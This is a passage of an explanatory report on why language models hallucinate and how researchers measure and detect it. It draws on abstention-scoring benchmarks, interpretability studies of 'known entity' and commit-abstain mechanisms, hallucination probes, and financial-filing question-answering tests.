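Stating the penalty also removes the need to agree on one value for every question. A missing ESTA and a wrong ropeway time call for very different thresholds, and the same model can do well on both by changing how often it abstains.

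### What happened when researchers stated the penalty

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They compared each model's normal answers with those from a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers the question twice and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

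The table shows results for questions that didn't mention scoring. Each share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

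For three of the four models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. Stating that abstentions earned half a point, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1, was enough alone to raise Grok 4's normal score on the penalised scale from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Gemini 3 Pro, already at 0.43, gained only 0.03. Adding the check raised all four scores further. When the stated penalty was zero, a version of the check that picked the better of two answers also slightly raised accuracy, so it no longer put a developer at a disadvantage.

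The models did not adjust enough to higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

This experiment shows that a different test would favour a more careful system, but not that developers would adopt the test or that training on it would produce better travel plans. The researchers note that users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, someone who asks when the last ropeway goes down a mountain is unlikely to add that giving a wrong time would be nine times as bad as giving no time.

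Training can also reward abstention directly, so that users do not have to ask for it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled this trade-off. A higher reward raises the confidence a model needs before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so too high a reward would make a model abstain even when it probably knows the answer.

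### Benchmarks and scores in late 2026

Some prominent tests now penalise wrong answers. Anthropic has reported a "net score" for its models, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same measure in AA-Omniscience, a test with 3,000 questions on subjects such as business, law, health and software. Models answer without using search.

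When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on its scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement was probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

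Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest accuracy, at 79%. With a net score of 67, it must have given wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and no full answer to the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 12/21, or about 57%.

Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B came third at 8% and, judging by its name, is a very small model with 1.7 billion weights. A model doesn't need to know much to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Neither a low hallucination rate nor high accuracy alone therefore proves that an assistant is both useful and careful. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes an earlier case from 2026, in which GPT-5.5 came first on a broad index of ability but was more likely than its competitors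 to give wrong answers with confidence.

The same company publishes that index, and hallucination has little weight in the current version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for another 10% and still gives no credit for abstaining. Outside the index, the company runs a stricter test of legal work, in which any material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

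Because of how the index measures hallucination, a model near the top of the ranking can lose points by answering one more question correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 unanswered. If it answers one of those nine correctly, its accuracy rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, rises from 12/21 to 12/20. This subtracts 0.14 points, so its total score falls slightly.

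## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

Kalai and colleagues argue that training leaves models with a tendency to guess. Assistants also decline some questions, however, and researchers have looked inside models for what separates guessing from declining. They have found signals that often show when a model lacks a fact, and several ways it can produce an answer anyway.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

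A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the numbers it computes with them depend on the text it is processing. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers. Anyone who has a model's weights can record these lists, which are its internal activity, but it is hard to find out what the numbers represent.

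One method is to look for a direction, which is a set of multipliers, one for each number in the model's activity. Suppose the activity is three numbers, (2, −1, 3), and the direction is (0.5, 0, 1). Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a score of 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. If the score is high whenever the text mentions a museum and near zero otherwise, the direction represents museums. Researchers call a direction with a recognisable meaning a feature. To find many features at once, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activity numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

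A high score shows that a feature tends to be active when museums come up, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and let the model continue, which they call steering. Adding twice the direction above turns (2, −1, 3) into (3, −1, 5), which strengthens the museum feature. In a test of this kind described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

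### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

One feature was active on names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are altered titles of a real film and a real song. The same two features worked for all four kinds of name.

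The researchers then steered the assistant version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, as it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

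These features seem to work partly through attention. Some parts of the model carry facts from a name to the position where the answer begins, and they give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature lowered this weight even for known names, which would make facts about those names harder to retrieve.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so post-training probably made use of a signal that was already there. Adding random features at the same strength gave a useful comparison. But the changes they made were large, around twice the size of the activity itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the two features matter at their normal strength.

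### A default to decline

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of features is active by default and leads the model to respond that it lacks information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default and let the model answer. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin did not suppress it, so the model declined to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

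The same thing can happen without interference. If a name is familiar but the model has stored few facts about the person, the name can still switch off the default of declining to answer, so the model writes a plausible answer. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

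This account is incomplete. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method that traces the computation through a "replacement model", which approximates parts of the real model with parts that are easier to interpret. Some of what it shows may therefore come from the method rather than the real model. Steering the real model supported most of the account, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

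### A canyon with a familiar name

This mechanism might explain the invented "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", though nobody has published a study of what happened inside the chatbot that named it. The name seems to combine those of two real places, so features for familiar names might respond to it and switch off the model's default of declining to answer. With no stored facts about such a canyon, the model would then produce a likely description of one, much as Claude named a likely paper for Karpathy.

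The altered titles suggest that this would not always happen, since the feature for unknown names responded to "Turquoise Submarine" even though it also consists of familiar words. It is also unclear whether the tourists' question mentioned the canyon. If they only asked for a good hike, the model wrote the name itself, and the request contained no unfamiliar name that could have led the model to decline. The experiments on familiar names don't cover that situation.

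### When the signal to decline is too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it has written anything. They listed 17 tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then calculated the margin

Δ = z_answer − z_decline

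where z_answer is the highest raw score of any answering token and z_decline is the highest of any declining token. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, the margin of Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25. At a temperature of 1, this makes the best answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the best declining token.

The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column gives comparable travel or finance questions, which were not part of the study.

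| Question set | Why some questions have no answer | A comparable question |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer, as with future events | What will Gap earn next year? |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage provided does not contain it | What guidance did Gap give? (with only a 10-Q that contains none) |
| MuSiQue | One of several necessary documents is missing | Can we get from the museum to dinner by 6 p.m.? (with no bus timetable) |

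The sign of the margin matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. In most of the others, the model began to answer and then changed course.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the margin separates the two kinds of question. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The mean was 0.811, and results for individual models and question sets ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. The models' activity therefore contained a good deal of information about whether a question could be answered.

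Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average (the paper gives 29.6% elsewhere). The share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards declining 32% of the answerable questions.

Next, the researchers looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. They put an adjustable gate on each candidate part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then, in separate runs, they pushed all the gates towards open and towards closed. Gates on unimportant parts moved with the push, while those on important parts resisted it. The important parts made up 2% to 12% of each model, with a median of 5.2%.

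The parts of the model that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers than the parts that promote declining. The contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up correctly declining. In those cases, the margin in favour of answering then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to become negative.

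The researchers also strengthened each group of parts. Moderately strengthening the parts that promote declining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that the model wrongly refused from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying these parts' output by 1,000 did not eliminate wrongful answers. Multiplying the other group's output by ten almost eliminated wrongful refusals.

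The two groups of parts have overlapping roles, although an early push and a late correction is a reasonable summary of the timing. In a worked example in the paper, a part counts as promoting declining even though it pushes towards answering on both kinds of question. And when the researchers removed the parts that promote answering, far more decisions switched from declining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%). Their explanation is that these parts also help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

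Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of 16 to 64 important parts per model. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen other parts reached only about 69%, so the choice of parts mattered. The best earlier method they tested reached about 79%. The classifier also improved on the margin in all 24 tests with two new question sets. Those tests included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion weights.

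Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions, as wrongful refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, which fits the paper's other figures, wrongful answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. A more careful assistant would need a stricter threshold and would refuse more often.

Another experiment supports the idea that internal confidence affects whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. The less confident a model was in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain in the second. Gemma 3 27B abstained less often when the researchers shifted its internal activity towards high confidence, and more often when they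 shifted it towards low confidence. These shifts were only 1.5% to 6% of the size of the model's activity, far smaller than those in the study of familiar names.

However, the instructions urged the models to choose the fifth option unless an answer was clearly correct. An ordinary request for a travel plan includes no such instruction. Kumaran and colleagues also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, even with these instructions.

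### Probes that flag invented names

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. The simplest kind uses one direction and a constant:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers for a token, w is the direction, and b is a constant. The score w·h comes from multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the results. If the probe looks for invented names, p is the estimated probability that the token is part of one. With a score of 4 and a constant of −3, p is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%.

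In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as a model writes them. They collected long answers from several open models and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the details with web search. They then trained the probes on labels marking which tokens belonged to unsupported details. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on one set of long factual answers.

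| Method | AUROC | Unsupported details caught when 10% of supported ones are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did about as well on medical answers, a subject absent from their training data. A simple probe adds almost no computation and doesn't change the model's output.

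But a 10% false-alarm rate is high for a long text. Suppose a travel plan contains 100 names, ten of them invented. The best probe would catch about seven of the invented names but also flag nine of the 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

The labels also contained errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude found 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The scores in the table therefore measure agreement with Claude's imperfect labels.

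Stopping the model whenever a probe gave a high score made its answers to short questions more accurate. But Obeso and colleagues report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they do not consider the method ready for practical use. The probe can also miss false relationships between real things, such as a wrong closing time for a real museum, because there is no invented name to detect.

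### Errors that look like memories

Such mistakes can be hard to detect because the model may produce them in much the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The two names often appear together, so the model associates them strongly and gives the wrong city. The same association produces the right answer when the question is where he studied.

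The researchers asked two open models 12,293 factual questions. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the name in the question and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations with the name, while a small one suggested a guess with little connection to it. For LLaMA-3-8B, they counted 1,406 errors based on associations and 7,381 apparent guesses.

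Detectors separated the loosely connected guesses from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. They did worse on errors based on associations, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. When trained to decline, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to loosely connected guesses, but only 33% of those that had led to errors based on associations.

The researchers chose the first group of errors for its dependence on the name, which guaranteed some of its similarity to correct answers. But the two were also similar in other measurements, such as how strongly the model represented the name. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activity mainly shows whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

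Errors based on associations made up nearly 30% of the wrong answers about the most popular subjects and about 1% of those about the least popular. The researchers did not test opening hours, but if the pattern holds there, a probe might be more useful for an obscure village museum than for a famous one, where a closing time from another season could look like ordinary recall.

### One error leads to another

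Once a model writes a wrong detail, that detail becomes part of the context, and what the model writes next tends to fit it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed that this can lead a model to make claims it would otherwise reject. In one test, they listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of the cities. The answer was always no. When a model wrongly began with "yes", it then described a route that included a flight not on the list.

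The researchers then asked the models about these false details in a new conversation. Across this test and two others, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false details as wrong, and an early version of ChatGPT identified 67%. In the flight test, the models had the full list of flights in their context both times, so missing information did not cause the errors. The models had committed to an answer in the first word and then written a justification for it.

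Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that were too hard to answer in one step. When they told the models to reason step by step before answering, the error rate on the flight questions fell to 30% or less. Many recent models reason this way by default, so the original error rates are out of date. A mistake in one step can still affect later ones.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after another unsupported claim in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

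The largest model was more accurate than the smallest whether or not the previous claim was supported. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 29% of the time in the largest model and 74% in the smallest. After an unsupported claim, the calculated rates were about 50% and 80%. The paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is true only in the narrow sense that an unsupported claim raised the chance of another by more in the largest model.

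After a model makes one unsupported claim, later ones may be harder to detect from its uncertainty. Chakrabarti found that uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token. A method that measures disagreement between sampled answers scored later unsupported claims 28% to 34% lower than the first.

Some of these runs of errors may occur because part of an answer covers an obscure subject. To test whether one error leads to others, Chakrabarti used a larger model to adjust the smaller model's probabilities after an error, at points where the two disagreed strongly. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the models constant, but it still used information from the larger model, which may account for some of the improvement.

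An error in a travel plan has many chances to spread, as when the plan for the sunset hike on Mount Misen relied on a wrong ropeway time. Nobody has reported whether ChatGPT would have given the correct time in a separate conversation.

### From short questions to whole plans

None of these studies looked inside a model as it wrote a full itinerary or a summary of a company's results. Anthropic reports that even for a prompt of only tens of words, its researchers needed a few hours to understand the fraction of the computation they could see. The commit-abstain study measured the first token of each answer. The only errors it covered came from unanswerable questions, but questions about a museum's closing time or a company's operating margin do have correct answers.

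The two studies of long answers come closer to travel plans and financial summaries, but their prompts mostly asked for facts about subjects such as people, scientific topics and court cases. Most of the experiments on internal activity used open models with 70 billion weights or fewer, because outside researchers cannot record the activity of closed models. The strongest chatbots of late 2026 are closed, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to them.

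The research on familiar names also explains little about mistakes in copying from a document. When Bing called Gap's 37.4% gross margin "adjusted", the company was well known and the correct label was in its press release. There is no reason to expect that a feature that detects unfamiliar names would have responded.

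## Financial summaries written with the document at hand

A chatbot with a company's results in its context can still get a figure wrong. Suppose a made-up company includes this table in its release for the third quarter of 2026:

| $ million | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 450 |
| Reported operating income | 40 | 36 |
| Adjusted operating income | 55 | 38 |

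The reported operating margin for 2026 is 40/500, or 8%, and the adjusted margin is 11%. A wrong figure could get into a summary of these results in at least six ways.

| Route | Example of a wrong statement |
|---|---|
| Right number, wrong label | The reported operating margin was 11% |
| Wrong row or column | Revenue for the quarter was $450 million |
| Calculation error | The reported operating margin was 12.5% (500/40 instead of 40/500) |
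| Memory overrides the page | Revenue a year earlier was $470 million (the company has since corrected this figure, but old web pages still give it) |
| The document does not contain the figure | The company expects revenue of $2.1 billion for the full year |
| The search fetched another document | Revenue for the quarter was $480 million (the second-quarter figure) |

Bing's description of Gap's reported gross margin as "adjusted" is an example of the first route. Readers often can't tell from the answer alone which route led to an error, as with Bing's stray figures, but researchers can separate the routes by controlling what text a model receives. Their tests provide the clearest evidence for wrong documents and missing figures as causes, partial evidence for wrong cells and calculation errors, and much less evidence about wrong labels and memory.

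### The wrong filing

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues compiled *FinanceBench* (2023), a set of 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies, with answers from 361 of their public filings. One question is about Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022, which was $63,078 million. The researchers gave 150 of the questions to language models in 16 set-ups and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. The table shows the results for GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time.

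| What the model received | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Passages from a search of all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Passages from a search of the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The right filing (shortened if too long) | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The right page or pages | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The search software splits the filings into passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Passages about operating income are similar across hundreds of filings, so a search for one company's figure can easily return a passage about another company or year. Limiting the search to the right filing raised the share of questions the model answered correctly from 19% to 50%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got wrong fell from 41%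 to 18%.

When a search works poorly, a model can decline to answer instead of giving a wrong figure. GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 both got 19% right when they searched all the filings, but GPT-4-Turbo mostly declined to answer the rest, while Llama 2 answered another 70% wrongly.

Even when given the right page, GPT-4-Turbo got 15% of the questions wrong, so these errors did not come from a failed search. Wrong answers in the test as a whole ranged from slightly inaccurate calculations to figures off by several orders of magnitude, and some reported growth as decline. Islam and colleagues did not count how many errors came from each cause.

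GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy with a full filing also fell from 78% to 25% when the question came before the filing instead of after it. The researchers suspected that the model lost track of the question over thousands of tokens. With only the relevant pages, it did slightly better when the question came first. The filings behind the 150 questions average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so some did not fit into the context windows of 2023.

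### Wrong cells and wrong sums

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models the right tables, so errors could not come from a failed search. They took sentences from annual reports that 453 large American companies in the S&P 500 index filed in 2024. They removed a figure from each sentence and asked the model to restore it using the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. They allowed for rounding and different formats when scoring, so "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" counted as the same answer.

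The main set contains 2,406 hidden figures. Most appear in a single table cell, but others require a calculation. The table shows the share that four models restored correctly.

| Model | All figures | One cell | One item across periods, such as yearly growth | Two items, such as a margin | Three or more items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
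| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% |

At least one of Claude's scores must be a misprint, because its scores on the four types give an overall score of about 92%, not 95.6%. The last column covers only ten figures, so one answer changes a score by ten percentage points.

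The three leading models got 3% to 9% of single cells wrong. Copying a cell takes no arithmetic, so calculation errors cannot explain these mistakes. The models may have read the wrong row or column, but some of the errors were only in the unit. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right number for 97.8% of all the hidden figures, so most of its errors involved something like a missing dollar sign. The test therefore doesn't show how often models read the wrong cell.

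Another common error was getting the scale wrong, for example by giving $150 instead of $150 million. Financial tables often state "in millions" once at the top, so the cell contains only "150". Correcting scale errors alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Scale errors resemble wrong labels in that the digits are right but the answer misdescribes them. However, FAITH can't detect when a model confuses reported and adjusted figures in its own writing, because the test hides only the number and leaves the label in the sentence. A chatbot writing a summary has to supply both. Hiding the word "adjusted" instead of the 38.7% would more directly test for the mistake in Bing's summary of Gap's results.

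Zhang, Fu and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. In a smaller set of 300 figures, which financial experts sorted by type, GPT-4.1 restored 93.9% of single cells but only 72.7% of figures based on two items. In the main set, though, Gemini and Llama did better on figures based on two items than on single cells. The researchers had sorted the main set using the explanations of models that gave the right answer, which may have distorted the comparison.

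The three leading models' scores may also be too high. The researchers used these models to decide which figures could be worked out from the tables, and kept a figure only if all three agreed that it could. This would have removed some of the questions the models found hardest.

One hidden figure shows how a calculation can go wrong even though each step looks reasonable. A property fund had paid $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. With the $20.2 million hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They had ignored the mortgage. A table in the report listed an 18.1% share of the centre and the matching share of its debt, $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these numbers:

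1. The total debt was 7.2/0.181, or $39.7 million.
2. The owners' own money was 62.1 − 39.7, or $22.4 million.
3. The fund's 90% of that was $20.2 million.

Gemini used the right method and gave the only correct answer, but it matched the published figure partly because of a rounding mistake. 7.2/0.181 is closer to 39.8, and the full calculation without rounding gives $20.1 million.

### Memory and the page

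FinanceBench and FAITH both use real filings, which may have been in the models' training data. If a model gives last year's profit instead of this year's, it may have read the wrong column or reproduced a figure from memory. One way to tell these causes apart would be to change a number in the filing and see whether the model gives the new value or the original. Neither test does this, so they don't show how often models answer from memory instead of from the filing.

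GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% of FinanceBench questions correctly without any document, which suggests that it could recall few of the right answers. Memory could still interfere with its reading of a document, because a model can also store a wrong or outdated figure. Bing's earnings forecast for Gap is not an example of such interference, because the release contained no full-year earnings forecast for a stored figure to override.

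### Figures that are not in the document

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested models on made-up documents, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details missing from a particular one, and the only right response was to say that the information was not there. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

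A chatbot is in the same position when someone asks for Gap's full-year forecast and the release doesn't contain one. Roig tested 35 open models with contexts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, although many models could not handle the longer ones. The table shows how often five of the models invented an answer, each at the temperature where it performed best.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
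|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

The median rate of invented answers at the shortest context length was about 25%. Most models invented more answers as the context grew, but the increase varied widely. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next started at about the same rate, but at 200,000 tokens one invented answers almost seven times as often as the other.

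No model stayed below 10% at the longest length, as Roig emphasises, but only 11 models were tested at that length, and the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among them. The change within a single model is therefore better evidence of the effect of length than a comparison of the best scores at each length.

The average filing in FinanceBench is close to Roig's middle length. The models' overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. But Roig made the contexts longer by adding documents, which also gave the models more similar facts to confuse. A single long annual report might cause fewer problems than several short documents of the same total length.

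Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these correctly at the shortest length and 61% at the longest. An investor asks this kind of question when requesting a company's total capital spending over eight quarters.

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent missing ones. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each found about 90% of the facts in a single document. When the requested information was missing, Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM only 3.4%. A test such as FAITH, in which every question has an answer, cannot reveal this difference.

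Developers often set the temperature to zero for factual work, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Roig compared this with temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 combinations and the lowest rate of invention in 42.

Temperature zero gave the lowest rate of invention in 42 of the 90 combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48. Roig concludes from this that higher temperatures reduce invention for most models. But if temperature made no difference, zero would give the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23, so the results if anything favour zero. The differences were mostly small, and the choice of model mattered far more.

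A temperature of zero had a clearer drawback with long contexts, where some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. At 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of 1. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, a model that always picks the most likely token keeps repeating it.

Roig tested no closed models and used no financial filings. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial test for a similar problem, in which the user uploads an irrelevant or empty document. Some evidence on more recent closed models comes from *HALC-Bench*, a commercial test in which Dilmegani asked 204 questions about metrics that were missing from the document. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro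 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score is not directly comparable.

### Recognising a wrong answer

A developer could try to catch these errors by having a second model compare each answer with the filing. In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They paired questions and excerpts from financial documents with answers that were either correct or hallucinated, and had people check the pairs. They then made longer versions of the excerpts, with the relevant passage in different places, and asked models to tell which answers were hallucinated.

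Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty with long documents. Training open models further on the PHANTOM data looked promising. Thrift, who summarises the paper on the accounting site Beancount.io, gives the longest context as 30,000 tokens, about a quarter of an average FinanceBench filing. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had the best F1 score, 0.882, while models with 7 billion weights did little better than guessing.

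An F1 of 0.882 is less impressive than it may look. If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss about 12 of every 100 wrong answers, and about 12 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms. If half the answers in the test were wrong, a program that flagged every answer would score an F1 of 0.67.

### Filings and analyst tasks in late 2026

Extracting a figure from a filing is now much easier for AI models. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues wrote in *FrontierFinance* (August 2026) that recent models had "largely saturated" tests of this kind, meaning that scores had little room left to rise. They placed several financial tests on a common scale of difficulty, and every FinanceBench question fell in the easy range. Researchers still use FinanceBench for other purposes. For example, *Bad Genius* (2026) uses it to compare the software around GPT-5.4.

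Even a low error rate can matter in a summary with many figures. If a model gets 99% of figures right and its errors are independent, a summary with 30 figures has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^30).

FrontierFinance tests the broader work of an investment analyst. Former analysts and bankers wrote 220 requests and 11,543 criteria for judging the answers, about 52 per request on average. An easy request is to find the earnings guidance Delta gave on its latest call with investors. A harder one is to identify the company Nike had named as a new partner, and then find how much of that partner's revenue depended on the deal. Three language models vote on whether an answer meets each criterion.

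Among models using a public set of tools, which included the SEC's database of filings and a calculator, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 49.2% of the criteria. The tools came from a later version of *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), a collection of 537 questions by financial experts. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues work for Samaya AI, which sells a financial research system. Their own system scored highest overall, with 56.0%.

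An answer fails a criterion if it gives the wrong figure or leaves the figure out, so these scores do not mean that half of what the models wrote was false. The experts marked some criteria as must-haves, without which an answer would be significantly incomplete. Claude Fable 5 met 57.6% of those and failed the other 42% through errors or important omissions. An answer could also contain invented facts without losing points, because the scoring does not penalize false statements that no criterion covers.

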